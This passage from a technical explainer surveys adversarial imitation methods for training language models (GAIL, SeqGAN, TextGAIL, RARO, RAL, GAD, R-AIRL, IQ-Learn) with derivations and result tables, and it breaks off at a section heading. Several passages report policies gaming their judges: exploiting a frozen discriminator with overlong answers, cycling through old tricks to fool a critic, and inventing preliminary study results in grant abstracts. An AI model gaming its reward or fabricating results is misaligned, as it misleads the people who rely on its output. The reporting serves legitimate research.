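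D is linked to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence less closely than the formula suggests, because each policy update treats the discriminator's scores as fixed, although the optimal scores change with q. With the scores fixed, a reward of D gives an update that lowers KL(p ‖ m), one of the two KL terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The updates for the log-odds and GAIL's own reward do lower the divergences their formulas suggest, which are reverse KL and the full Jensen–Shannon divergence respectively.

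This can matter when the student cannot copy the expert. In the earlier example with three answers, reverse KL was lower for the peaked student than for the uniform one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the uniform student (0.20 against 0.28), as is Vincze–Le Cam (0.34 against 0.49), but KL(p ‖ m) is slightly lower for the peaked one (0.11 against 0.13). If the student can match the expert exactly, these divergences all have the same minimum, and the choice between them mainly affects how smoothly training reaches it.

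### Why training is unstable

These formulas assume the best possible discriminator for the current policy. In practice the discriminator is an approximation fitted to a limited number of answers, and it can go wrong at both extremes.

Early in training, the policy's answers may be so easy to recognise that the discriminator gives all of them nearly the same low score. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that a perfect discriminator exists whenever the real and generated distributions do not overlap, and that it provides no useful gradient. In their experiments with images, a new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 training steps, even against a generator whose output already looked very good.

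A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in theory its distribution always overlaps with the expert's. But the discriminator may still be able to identify nearly every model answer in a batch from one formatting habit. Suppose D, its estimate of the probability that an answer came from the expert, ranges from 0.001 to 0.003 across those answers. With D as the reward, no answer is more than 0.002 from the average, so the policy barely changes. The log-odds range from −6.9 to −5.8, which preserves the differences between answers, but those differences are useful only if they reflect something real about the answers. Rescaling the rewards has the same weakness, since it magnifies noise along with any signal.

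At the other extreme, if the policy matches the expert perfectly, D\* equals ½ for every answer and the best discriminator can do no better than chance. In practice, a discriminator will still find accidental differences between finite batches of expert and policy answers, and the resulting rewards push the policy away from a good solution. Cai and colleagues' simplest discriminator failed in roughly this way. A large discriminator may also memorize the stored demonstrations and recognize them without learning anything about quality.

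Between these extremes, the reward keeps changing. If the expert's answers are longer than the policy's, the discriminator learns to score long answers higher, and the policy's answers grow. Once they are longer than the expert's, the discriminator starts to score short answers higher, and the policy reverses. Damani and colleagues saw large swings of this kind when their discriminator was given full stories, and steadier training when it was given summaries of plot and style. A rising average reward is also hard to interpret, because either the policy has improved or the discriminator has got worse. Current methods try to keep the two models in balance. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), for example, skips discriminator updates when the discriminator becomes too accurate.

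### Mode collapse and cost

Adversarial training can also cause mode collapse, where the policy gives only a few of the expert's answers, even if it can represent all of them.

Suppose the expert gives answers A and C half the time each, and the policy gives A 60% of the time and C 40%. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.45 and C at 0.56, so the policy should move toward C. But while the discriminator stays fixed, the policy earns the highest average reward by giving C every time. If the policy overshoots and gives A only 5% of the time, an updated discriminator will score A at 0.91, and the policy can recover because A still appears in one answer out of 20. If A has fallen to one answer in 10,000, a typical batch will not contain it, so the policy will not receive the high reward for giving it. SFT would keep raising the probability of A because A is in the demonstrations. The entropy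 bonus in GAIL's objective works against this collapse, although Ho and Ermon used it on only one of their nine tasks.

Sampling makes the method expensive. Ho and Ermon found GAIL efficient in its use of demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it had taken to train the expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward. For language models, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the time per training step with three sizes of T5, an older Google model:

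| Time per step (milliseconds) | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling for GAIL | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

A full GAIL step therefore took between three and six times as long as an SFT step. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because GAIL's batches also contained the sampled answers and so were larger. Current reasoning models generate much longer answers. Memory use roughly doubles if the discriminator is as large as the policy.

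### Early adversarial text generation

An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel slightly to make the image more realistic. This doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as a reward, which requires no gradient through the tokens.

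The generator was a small recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time, and the discriminator was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns. The generator first trained on real text with the ordinary log loss. To work out which tokens contributed to a good score, the program had the generator complete each unfinished sequence several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions. This gives every token its own reward but requires many extra samples.

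Yu and colleagues created artificial data with a randomly initialized network, the "oracle", whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured how unlikely the generator's sequences were under the oracle, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the same generator trained only with the log loss scored 9.04. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 53.6% of SeqGAN's poems to be written by humans, compared with 41.7% for log-loss training and 60.1% for real poems.

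When the generator took many steps for each discriminator update, it improved quickly, but the discriminator then fell behind and gave it misleading rewards. Training was stable when the discriminator was updated more often. For these small models, the main danger was therefore a weak discriminator rather than an overly accurate one.

The oracle test has a serious flaw. It measures −Σ q · log p, which equals the reverse KL plus the generator's entropy, so a generator can improve its score just by making its output less varied. A generator that repeats a single likely sequence can score extremely well.

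Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Language GANs Falling Short* by changing only the sampling temperature of a generator trained with the log loss. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

| Generator on the oracle test | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later adversarial method | 7.04 |
| Log loss, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
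| Log loss, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Log loss, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last generator wrote practically the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison has to vary the temperature and check quality at equal diversity. They also built their own adversarial generator, with most of the improvements other researchers had proposed, and tried 300 combinations of settings. Log-loss training still had the better trade-off between quality and diversity throughout, on both the artificial data and news text, with a sixth as many trials.

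On the news text, for example, the model trained with log loss scored 0.32 at a temperature of 0.8 for overlap with real five-word sequences (higher is better) and 0.41 for overlap among its own sentences (lower is better). LeakGAN scored 0.27 and 0.51. Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) reached the same conclusion with other measures in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*.

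Two observations by Caccia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training did more harm than good. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the best adversarial generators had long log-loss training beforehand and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training had changed them least. The researchers inferred that errors from training only on the expert's text mattered less than the difficulty of adversarial optimisation. That conclusion applies to small networks that had no general pretraining and wrote sentences without a prompt.

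Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, tried pretrained models instead. GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was the policy, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, was the discriminator. They made three other changes:

- The discriminator compared the policy's answer with a human answer to the same prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the policy's answer being the real one.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, limited the size of each policy update.
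- Human answers initially made up 30% of each policy batch, with a fixed positive reward, and this share fell during training.

Human raters compared TextGAIL's outputs with those of GPT-2 after ordinary SFT. TextGAIL won 59.6% of comparisons and lost 34.6% on writing a sentence from three given words, and it won 60.5% and lost 23.4% on story endings. The two methods did not differ significantly on two tasks without prompts, image captions and news sentences. The discriminator also seems to have learned something about meaning. In a separate test, it chose the sensible ending to a story 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for choosing the ending to which the SFT model assigned the higher probability. Without pretraining, the discriminator's accuracy was 51.2%.

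The gains depended on the stabilising measures. On the three-word task, TextGAIL's perplexity was 14.85, meaning it was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely options. Perplexity rose to 111 without PPO and to 133 without the human answers. Combining SeqGAN's method with pretrained models gave 140. Replacing the paired comparison with an ordinary discriminator raised perplexity only to 17.26.

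TextGAIL is a hybrid of adversarial imitation and SFT, because giving the human answers a fixed reward raises their probability much as SFT does. Its answers averaged only about 11 words. Later results have been mixed. Wulfmeier and colleagues got GAIL to work on T5 only after SFT, and found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, another Google model. Bou and colleagues used capable language models as discriminators and matched the results of training with a verifier on three reasoning tasks.

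## Adversarial training of reasoning models from example answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Most demonstrations don't include a reasoning trace. For example, an answer key lists results without the working, and a published poem comes without the poet's drafts. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use a discriminator to train language models on finished answers like these.

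### Why bare answers do not teach reasoning

The probability that a reasoning model gives answer y to prompt x is a sum over every trace z that it could write first:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Suppose a model writes a sound trace 10% of the time and then gives the expert's answer with probability 0.9. Otherwise it writes an unsound trace and gives that answer with probability 0.01. Its total probability of giving the expert's answer is the sum 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.01, or 0.099. Training that raised this sum would mostly teach the model to write sound traces more often. But a real model can write so many different traces that computing the sum or its gradient is impractical, as Cai and colleagues point out.

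Ordinary SFT omits the reasoning trace and raises the probability of the answer directly after the prompt, so it trains the model to answer without reasoning. This works for questions the model can answer at once but fails for questions that need intermediate steps, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. Bou and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-0.6B on 20,000 such products, and the model then got 0.5% of new products right. With reinforcement learning and a verifier, which let the model reason first, it got 93.8% right.

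Demonstrations that include traces avoid the problem. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe as SFT on the question, an expert's trace and the answer together. Someone has to supply those traces, though, and Cai and colleagues tested two methods that do not need them. In the first, the model wrote an explanation for each expert answer and then trained on both. In the second, the model wrote a trace and was rewarded according to the probability it then gave to the expert's answer. With a model of 7 billion parameters (7B), the two methods reached 48.6% and 49.3% on mathematics problems, compared with 42.3% for SFT. With a 1.5B model on arithmetic puzzles, they reached only 12.5% and 2.2%, compared with 40.7% for SFT. The untrained model could solve only 2% of the puzzles, so it probably had few good traces to learn from.

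### RARO: comparing two answers

Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by learning a reward r(x, y) that depends only on the prompt and the finished answer. Suppose a policy maximises this reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. The best such policy is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The aim is then to find the reward whose best policy gives the expert's answers the highest likelihood. The gradient of the log likelihood with respect to the reward model's weights is

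(1/β) · { E_expert[ ∇r(x, y) ] − E_π\*[ ∇r(x, y) ] }

Each update therefore raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. Sampling an answer takes only one trace, so the update doesn't need the sum over traces. In practice, the current policy replaces π\*. The result is a game much like GAIL's, but derived from the likelihood that SFT would maximise if the sum over traces were tractable.

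The method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons and then answers the question. As the critic, it receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards on mathematics tasks were as follows.

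| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.8 if it chooses between the two answers. At 52%, the expected reward is only 0.52, so declaring a tie gives a higher reward. The policy then gets a steady 0.6 for an answer as good as the expert's, instead of the random 0 or 1 it would get if the critic guessed.

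The derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time, so the pairwise version is a practical addition. For problems with a single correct answer, the pairwise critic resembles a verifier. If the policy's final answer matches the expert's, the critic cannot tell them apart and should declare a tie. If the answers differ, a perfect critic would pick the expert's, and the policy would get a reward of 0. The actual critic declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons, but the final 1.5B policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so many wrong answers probably earned the tie reward.

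In each training step, the policy writes 16 answers to each question, the critic compares them with the expert's, and the program updates both roles in one batch. Half of the critic's training comparisons use policy answers from a *replay buffer*, which stores answers from earlier in training.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations for this task. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers used only the final answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each.

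| Result (%) | Before training | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B, wins against the published poem | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

SFT on answers alone made the two larger models slightly worse at DeepMath. RARO beat SFT in every case, but the gap between RARO and training with a verifier on DeepMath did not shrink consistently as model size increased.

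RARO's gain on Countdown came from search. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 33.1% of puzzles, fewer than SFT. With 4,096 tokens, twice the limit used in training, it solved 61.3%, while SFT stayed at 40.7% at every token limit. In one published trace, the model had to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, and found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its 20th attempt. It had tried one combination three times and labelled a result of 36 "too low". The critic receives only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize such mistakes if that answer is right.

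After training, the critic can also help choose among sampled answers. A knockout tournament among 16 answers, with four critic votes per match, raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. This method requires 16 answers and 60 critic judgments per question.

The poetry result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 chose the winners, with no human readers involved, and because the rewards oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues compare the oscillation to a powerful discriminator overfitting to passing features of the generated text. The tie reward may have contributed, since for poetry the critic earned 0.5 for declaring a tie, which is no more than it would earn on average by guessing a winner at random.

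The researchers also removed one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath run:

| Version | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic answers without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two differences could be noise. The other three changes removed most or all of RARO's advantage over SFT. Without reasoning, the critic labelled every comparison a tie. Without the replay buffer, training began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, apparently because the policy was cycling through old ways of fooling the critic that it could no longer detect.

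### RAL: a separate judge

Bou and colleagues use a simpler discriminator in Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). A separate language model, the judge, receives the prompt and one answer, but not the policy's reasoning trace. It writes no reasoning and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to A, or zero if the answer is in the wrong format.

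Adversarial training can teach multiplication even though the judge doesn't always need to calculate a product to reject a wrong answer. For 4,321 × 5,678, it can reject an answer ending in 5 because the last digits, 1 and 8, multiply to 8. Once the policy always gets the last digit right, that digit no longer helps the judge, which has to rely on other features. Bou and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can act as a curriculum in this way. In their runs, answers closer to the correct product tended to get higher scores, and this relationship was stronger with larger judges.

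The experiments tested RAL on three tasks with verifiers, which were used only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplication, Countdown-Code and a chemistry task. In Countdown-Code, the model writes the solution to an arithmetic puzzle into a small program. In the chemistry task, it converts a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation, into a formula, so CCO (ethanol) becomes C2H6O. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B parameters for multiplication, 1.7B for Countdown-Code and 8B for the chemistry task.

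| Training method | Multiplication (accuracy) | Countdown-Code (average reward) | Chemical formulas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| RL with a verifier | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

In Countdown-Code, a readable but wrong solution earns 0.2. If all solutions were readable, an average score of 0.878 would mean the model solved about 85% of the puzzles, and SFT's 0.449 would mean about 31%.

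With a large enough judge, RAL scored within the margin of error of the verifier on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. But SFT beat both on chemical formulas. Working out a formula is mostly counting atoms, which the 8B model could apparently learn to do without writing out intermediate steps. This is a reason to try SFT first even when there are no traces, since it is an easy way to find out whether the task needs them.

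Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL outperforms the verifier on formulas because its judge can score some wrong answers higher than others. The policy writes eight answers per prompt, and the reinforcement learning step compares their rewards. If the policy is right 10% of the time, all eight answers are wrong for about 43% of prompts, and a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 provides no signal on those prompts. They did find that more groups of answers had usable differences in reward under RAL. However, a third method that multiplied the judge's score by the verifier's 0 or 1 reached 77.6%, even though it also gave every wrong answer zero. Partial credit for wrong answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

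The judge also had slightly more information than the reference answers. For Countdown-Code, its prompt listed the rules of the puzzle and stated whether the policy had altered the test file. This is still much less than a verifier would provide, and someone could write down a few rules for most real tasks too.

### Why RAL matched a verifier and RARO did not

No published work has tested RARO and RAL on the same task, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. On Countdown, RARO was only 3.3 points behind the verifier, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on each score. It fell much further behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. RAL's three tasks all have answers that a judge can check in part, and Bou and colleagues did not try anything like DeepMath. RAL might do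 worse than RARO on such a task, because its judge scores the policy's answer without an expert answer to compare it with.

Judge size has the best experimental support, because Bou and colleagues varied it while keeping the policy and other settings fixed. RAL also fell well short of the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code when its judge was the same size as the policy, as in RARO. On Countdown-Code, small judges stopped helping or made the policy worse, a 14B judge came close to the verifier, and a 32B judge, 19 times the size of the policy, surpassed it.

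Longer training also helped. On multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B judges had nearly caught up with the verifier after 2,000 steps and fully caught up by 3,000. The 32B judge on Countdown-Code needed 4,000 steps. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each run's best held-out result, which gives longer runs more chances of a lucky high score. Cai and colleagues instead kept sampling equal across methods where possible. RARO needed more steps than the verifier to reach the same accuracy on Countdown, so equal training put it at a disadvantage.

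The starting models also differed, since Qwen3 models could already reason at length and Qwen2.5 models had to learn to. I can't even guess exactly how much each of these causes contributed, but a larger critic would be the obvious thing to try first on DeepMath.

### Writing tasks without a verifier

Matching a verifier has little practical use on tasks that already have one, so Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to scientific writing, with 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. The prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without mentioning biomedicine. With a 14B judge, nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell and then returned to about its starting level.

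For comparison, they trained the same policy against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a real abstract alongside each generated one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but in the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic outside biomedicine.

The largest experiment used about 20,000 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Qwen3-32B wrote an abstract from each proposal's title, and a judge with 235 billion parameters scored it. Evaluators then received a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they were wrong, so 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

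| Source of the generated abstract | Five language models fooled (%) | Human experts fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 35 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | at most 4 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 21 |

The experts all had a doctorate in a biomedical field or were working towards one. Their result for RAL has a margin of error of 9 points, and they had already found the untrained model hard to recognise, so the evidence that RAL improved on it is much weaker for humans than for language models. The comparison with the three commercial models is also not quite fair, because those models received only a prompt and no training on the 20,000 examples.

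An abstract can also fool an expert without being a good proposal. One of the successful abstracts describes invented preliminary studies in which a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. Real abstracts report preliminary results, so a policy that imitates them from a title alone learns to invent some. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real results, which seems necessary before anyone uses the method to write proposals.

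### GAD: imitating a teacher that provides only text

The expert is often a commercial model that returns text without its probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use adversarial imitation for this case in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, and call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). They applied it to general chat and did not try to teach reasoning.

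Their discriminator gives each answer a score s, which can be any number. Training minimises

L = −log σ( s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer) )

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The student's reward is its own answer's score. Both models first go through a warm-up, in which the student does one round of SFT on the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. *SODA* (2026), a paper on a related distillation method, describes this warm-up as a requirement of GAD.

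Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and used them to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024. GPT-4o graded the models' answers. On the main chat test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. On Dolly, a set of instructions from a different source, SFT lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2 and GAD raised it to 50.4.

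These gains are consistent but hard to interpret, because fewer than two points separated the untrained student from the teacher on the main test. Answer length may also have contributed to them, since language models used as graders often favour longer answers. GAD's answers averaged 439 tokens on that test, compared with 319 after SFT and 329 for the teacher. However, human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons with SFT or the untrained student.

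A larger discriminator did not help. For a 3B student, replacing a 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7B student, replacing a 7B discriminator with a 14B one made almost no difference. This seems to contradict RAL, but the tasks are different. A more capable judge of multiplication can detect more kinds of wrong answer. In open-ended chat, a more capable discriminator may simply become better at recognising the teacher's style, and GAD has no rule like RAL's for pausing the judge when it becomes too accurate. A larger judge probably helps only if the additional differences it detects are ones the student should learn from.

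### R-AIRL: learning from expert traces

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, which requires an expert's reasoning as well as the answer. Its discriminator can score every token of a trace, which might show where the reasoning goes wrong.

Expert traces are labelled positive unless they have been altered. A policy trace is positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative otherwise. The negatives also include expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a reversed sign. Both classes therefore contain text in both styles, so style is less useful to the discriminator for telling them apart. With Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, accuracy was 56% when the labels depended on agreement, compared with 31% when all expert traces were positive and all policy traces negative.

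But on these datasets, agreement with the expert's answer is essentially what a verifier checks. The researchers describe R-AIRL as needing no verifier, and it does run without verifier software, but it uses much the same information. Using correctness directly as the reward worked better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although often by only a few points. Because R-AIRL as published relies on agreement with the expert's answer, it is a poor choice for poetry or grant proposals, where two good answers will hardly ever match word for word.

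Scoring every token also made training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy on school mathematics with one score per trace, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score for every token. One score per trace was best in seven of the nine combinations.

The token scores were more useful for finding errors. The researchers inserted one mistake into each correct solution in a set and looked for the largest drop in reward. With a discriminator based on Llama-3.1-8B, that drop was within one token of the mistake 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The learned reward also helped to choose among 16 sampled answers in 26 of 27 settings. Finding errors this way might be useful even for a model trained by another method.

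### Keeping the two models in balance

These experiments show most clearly that the discriminator has to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze theirs, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The fixed Haiku judge failed in a similar way, although it had never been trained on the policy's answers.

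How much to train the discriminator is less clear. RAL skips discriminator updates when a running average of the discriminator's accuracy exceeds a threshold, usually 75%, but makes one anyway after 50 skips in a row. R-AIRL instead updates the discriminator three times for each policy update, because updating it once left it too far behind. On DeepMath, RARO weighted the critic's part of the loss eight times as heavily as the policy's. These choices are compatible if the aim is to keep the discriminator slightly ahead of the policy, but the right setting seems to depend on the task.

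The evidence for the other techniques varies:

- **Warm-up.** Without a warm-up for the discriminator, GAD with a 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below SFT's 49.2. Without one for the student, it scored 49.7, compared with 50.8 for the full method.
- **Replay.** RARO, R-AIRL and RAL's grant experiment all train the discriminator on some old answers. RARO's ablation shows a clear benefit.
- **Paired comparisons.** Comparing answers improved on judging them singly in RARO, and GAD's paired loss beat ordinary classification by 1.0 point with a 3B student. RAL worked without either.
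- **Weight averaging.** In the grant experiment, a slowly changing average of the judge's weights computed the rewards. Bou and colleagues did not test its effect separately, and the fooling rate still fluctuated.
- **Reward clipping.** R-AIRL limits extreme rewards, but accuracy was 58% without a limit and between 52% and 58% with various limits, so this probably matters little.

### Compute

Although RARO has two roles, its steps took only about 15% longer than those of training with a verifier on Countdown (310 seconds compared with 270) and 32% longer on DeepMath (330 compared with 250). RARO also needs more steps, which adds more to the total training time than the slower steps do.

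| Method | Work for each scored answer | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|
| RARO | The critic writes out its reasoning about two answers | 16 H100 GPUs for 1.5B and 3B models, 32 for 7B; total time not reported |
| RAL | The judge processes one answer and outputs one token | Steps and batch sizes only; GPU time not reported |
| GAD | The discriminator processes one answer and outputs a score | About 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs for a 14B student |
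| R-AIRL | The discriminator scores one or more tokens of a trace | 4 A100-class GPUs, with compressed weights and small trainable adapters; total time not reported |

Cai and colleagues ran SFT on 8 H100 GPUs at every model size. GAD's 480 GPU-hours would be expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for most companies.

RAL's large judges may need less compute than their size suggests. Running a model takes compute roughly proportional to its parameter count times the number of tokens, so a 1.7B policy that writes 4,000 tokens uses about as much as a 32B judge that processes 200. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since training a 32B judge takes far more of it than training a 1.7B policy. Developers can discard the judge after training, so it adds no compute or memory when the finished model is used.

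## Offline inverse reinforcement learning: adding a value function to supervised fine-tuning

Much of the difficulty of adversarial imitation comes from keeping two models in balance. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single network can represent both the policy and the reward, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary minimisation. The method, inverse soft Q-learning, was for simulated control tasks and Atari games. In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewrote it for language models as SFT plus a penalty. Their version can train on stored demonstrations without sampling answers from the model.

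### Reward, value and policy in one network

IQ-Learn uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total of reward and bonus that the best policy can expect from that state onward. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the corresponding total if the policy chooses token a next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

Here s′ is the text with a appended, and γ is a discount, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count less. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the Q-values determine both the value and the best policy:

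V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

A language model already converts its raw scores into probabilities this way, so the scores can serve as Q-values. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "blue" with a score of 2 and "grey" with a score of 0. V is then 2.13, and the probability of "blue" is exp(2 − 2.13), or 0.88. If the value after "blue" is 1.5 and γ is 1, the reward for choosing "blue" is 2 − 1.5, or 0.5.

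Combining the equations gives the reward in terms of the value and the policy:

r(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · V(s′)

One set of scores therefore determines the policy, the value and the reward, and training needs no discriminator. But the policy alone does not determine the other two. Adding 10 to every score in a state raises V by 10 and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. SFT only adjusts probabilities, so it leaves V more or less arbitrary.

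### From a game to a penalty

IQ-Learn starts from a game much like GAIL's, with a reward in place of the discriminator:

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[ r ] − E_π[ r ] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first two terms are the average total rewards of the expert's and the policy's answers. H is the bonus for varied behaviour, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Four steps remove the second player.

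1. **Solve for the policy.** The equations above already give the best policy for any reward. Its total of reward and bonus is V(s₀), the value at the prompt, so the second and third terms become −V(s₀).
2. **Rewrite that value along the expert's answer.** V(s₀) is the discounted sum of V(s) − γ · V(s′) over the tokens of any answer, because the intermediate values cancel and the value after the end marker is 0. Using the expert's answer here avoids sampling from the model.
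3. **Substitute.** The reward minus V(s) − γ · V(s′) is log π(a | s). What remains is the log probability of the expert's tokens, minus ψ.
4. **Choose the penalty.** Wulfmeier and colleagues use the squared reward, averaged over the expert's tokens. This corresponds to the χ² divergence, Σ (q − p)² / p, which is large if the policy often does things that the expert rarely does.

Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

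L = Σₜ { − log π(yₜ | sₜ) + λ · [ V(sₜ) + log π(yₜ | sₜ) − γ · V(sₜ₊₁) ]² }

where λ is the weight of the penalty and the sum runs over the tokens of an expert answer. The first term is the SFT loss. The second ties each token's log probability to the change in value from before the token to after it.

If λ is zero, only SFT remains, except that the derivation gives later tokens slightly less weight when γ is below 1. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equivalence for IQ-Learn with no penalty and no discount, and concludes that SFT implicitly learns a reward for every token. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a similar claim about pretraining. The mathematics is right, but the equivalence alone does not show that the reward measures anything useful, because any set of scores, even an untrained network's, is optimal for some reward.

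### The penalty for a three-token answer

Suppose the prompt is again "The color of the sky" and the expert's answer consists of "is", "blue" and the end marker. The discount is 1, and the model's scores imply the values below.

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Value before | Value after | Implied reward | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.495 | 0.245 |
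| blue | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.023 | 0.001 |
| end marker | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

The SFT loss is 0.380 and the squares add up to 0.248. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.380 + 0.5 × 0.248 = 0.504. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the first token, where the value falls by 0.6 but the token's log probability accounts for only 0.105 of the fall.

The model could eliminate this penalty without changing any probability by setting the values before the three tokens to 0.380, 0.274 and 0.051, each the total SFT loss from that token onward. V would then predict how surprising the rest of the expert's answer will be. If every prompt has just one expert answer, a flexible enough network can always fit such values. Any effect on the policy then has to come from the weights that the values and probabilities share, and the size of that effect is hard to predict from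 theory.

The penalty's effect is more predictable when the expert's answers vary. If an expert answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and each answer is a single token, no value at the prompt can match both log probabilities unless they are equal. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model answers A about 55% of the time, compared with 60% under SFT.

So the penalty makes the model more varied than the expert. That may be good if A and B are both good, but it also makes rare mistakes more likely. With the same λ, if the expert gives an answer 2% of the time, the model would give it about 7% of the time.

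### Results on T5 and PaLM 2

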